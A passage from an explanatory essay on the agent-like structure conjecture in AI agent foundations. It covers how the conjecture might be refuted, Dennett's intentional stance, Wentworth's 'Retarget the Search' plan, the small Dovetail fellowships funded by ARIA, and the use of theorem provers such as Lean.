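Suppose a learner has to predict a yes-or-no answer from 20 yes-or-no facts. There are 1,048,576 combinations of facts. If every rule is equally likely, a learner who has seen the answers for half of the combinations still knows nothing about the other half. But if the answer depends on one of the facts, there are only 40 possible rules, and six well-chosen examples are enough to identify the right one.

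The real world has regularities that make learning possible. Wentworth's examples include the finite speed of information and physical laws that are the same everywhere and at all times. He requires a disproof of the conjecture to hold even in environments with such regularities. Altair asked in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023) whether these properties could also contribute to a richer theory of agents.

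The existing theorems use much cruder assumptions. For example, the 2025 theorem assumes that every state stays reachable, which is false even in Sokoban. A general proof would need assumptions weak enough to hold in such cases but strong enough to ensure that fixed rules fail, and no one has found a set that meets both requirements.

### Whether anything could refute it

Wentworth would accept a proof in any mathematical framework that plausibly applies to the real world, but a disproof has to rule out a proof in all such frameworks. His model for a disproof is Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved it for one system of arithmetic, but the argument carries over to any other system that can express enough arithmetic. Wentworth also allows a proof to add conditions, such as robustness.

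These rules make the conjecture very hard to refute. A defender can answer each counterexample with a new condition, as happened with the bomb and the computer exploit. Wentworth admits that whether a condition is too restrictive is subjective, and wants judges to explain their reasons.

Mathematicians often rescue a conjecture in this way. Euler's formula for solids with flat faces is that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but for a square picture frame with bevelled corners it gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Mathematicians kept the formula by restricting it to solids that have no holes and meet some other conditions. This was an improvement because anyone can see whether a solid has a hole without first checking the formula. Robustness and distance are similarly useful conditions because one can define both without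 looking inside the system, whereas excluding systems that lack a planner would require looking inside.

Specific versions of the conjecture are easier to refute, as the lamp example shows for Altair's limit statement. A disproof general enough to satisfy Wentworth might be a method that turns any agent into a system that has no separate parts and performs as well, without making it bigger or slower. Flint's method does the first half but generally needs more computation.

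### Dennett's objection

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that it is a mistake to look inside a system to find out whether it is really an agent. He distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. For a housekeeping robot, the physical stance starts from its motors and circuits, and the design stance from what its parts and software are meant to do. The intentional stance starts from the beliefs and desires the robot ought to have, given its situation and purpose. A chess program works very differently from a human mind, but anyone who assumes it "wants" to win and "knows" the rules can predict that it will avoid obviously bad moves.

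Dennett counts a system as an agent if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. He warns against trying to separate systems that really have beliefs from those that are merely convenient to describe as having them. He imagines Martians so intelligent that humans are as simple to them as thermostats are to humans. If they could predict everything people do from physics alone, they would not need to attribute beliefs to anyone. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends partly on who is predicting it, although the patterns in its behaviour are objective.

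If Dennett is right, a lookup table that behaves exactly like an agent is an agent, and the conjecture isn't about agency. It is still a factual claim about mechanisms, and whether it is true has practical consequences. Suppose two robots tidy a kitchen equally well. One has a stored goal that its planner reads, and the other has thousands of habits that together produce a tidy kitchen. An engineer could make the first robot tidy the living room by changing its stored goal, but would have to retrain the second. One critic of Dennett's view defines a system as having a utility function if someone can change a part of it to make it achieve different goals.

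Wentworth's plan depends on this difference. In *The Plan*, he hopes to look through an AI system's internal concepts for a good goal and then point its search process at that goal, a step he calls "Retarget the Search". The step would be impossible in a system like the second robot. The intentional stance can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, where safety researchers most want to know what a system will do.

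The two approaches may be compatible. Martin Biehl, who helped prove the good regulator theorem for embodied agents, has a small project on combining the physical and intentional stances, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency as part of *Mathematics for Safe AI*.

### Few people and short projects

Very few people have worked on the conjecture, and most of them only briefly. Altair began independent research in agent foundations in 2022. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he declined to give time estimates and expected even incremental results to take years. He hoped to have enough for a paper by the end of his third year.

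In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025), Altair wrote that three years of research had not produced a result. He ran the fellowship on a $60,000 grant, and by mid-February 2025 its four fellows had worked about 1,000 hours in total, roughly half a year for one full-time person. They spent most of the first three months learning the background, as Altair's AI Safety Camp team had done, and each worked on a different project. They wrote explanations of existing work and two posts with small original results, but no papers.

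Dovetail's next fellowship was part of another of the 15 ARIA projects, which receive up to £500,000 each, compared with £59 million for ARIA's main programme on AI safety. This fellowship was also short. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* offered four to six people ten weeks of work, with a full year for some. Newcomers typically need about six weeks to learn the basic concepts, and Dovetail did not expect results within ten. One suggested project was to find more plausible goals for the 2025 world-model theorem. This cohort was more productive than the previous one. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists talks by Cifuentes and Cross on what became two of the 2026 theorems. Dovetail then advertised another ten-week programme, *Research Fellowship (2026)*.

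The wider field is small too. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (*Announcing*, 2025) planned for about 35 people at a March 2026 conference on agent foundations. Wentworth and Lorell might otherwise have returned to the conjecture, but they are mostly looking for the next advance on natural abstraction and don't yet know what it will look like.

In *Agent foundations* (2025), Altair also argues that the research is hard in an unusual way. He says researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study. He sees no role for experiments in his own work, because very powerful agents don't exist yet and, in his view, current AI models don't show what he is trying to understand. He compares the task to Turing's work on computation, which didn't depend on experiments. One commenter objects that researchers can test both people and current models, and that computation may be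 unusual in having such a neat definition. Another commenter defends Altair's approach with examples of concepts that came from pure thought, including information theory and Einstein's work on simultaneity.

The critic has the better case on this conjecture, because any definition of agent structure has to classify systems like the Sokoban network. Researchers learned how that network plans only by training it and examining its internals.

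AI systems that prove theorems could speed up part of the work. During the first fellowship, Altair tried to hire people to write proofs of the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but he gave up because the cost seemed far too high. In 2026, people using Claude models worked on a question about natural latents, asking whether a deterministic summary can always replace a partly random one with only a limited loss of accuracy. They produced proofs in Lean and reduced a constant in the error bound from 698 to less than 7.

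That question already had an exact mathematical statement. Nobody appears to have given an AI prover a precise version of the agent-like structure conjecture, and *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* describes almost all of the group's ideas as "pre-mathematical". A prover could still help test definitions. Given a formula for struct and a class of environments, it could look for counterexamples: short, fast programs that perform well but score close to zero on struct.
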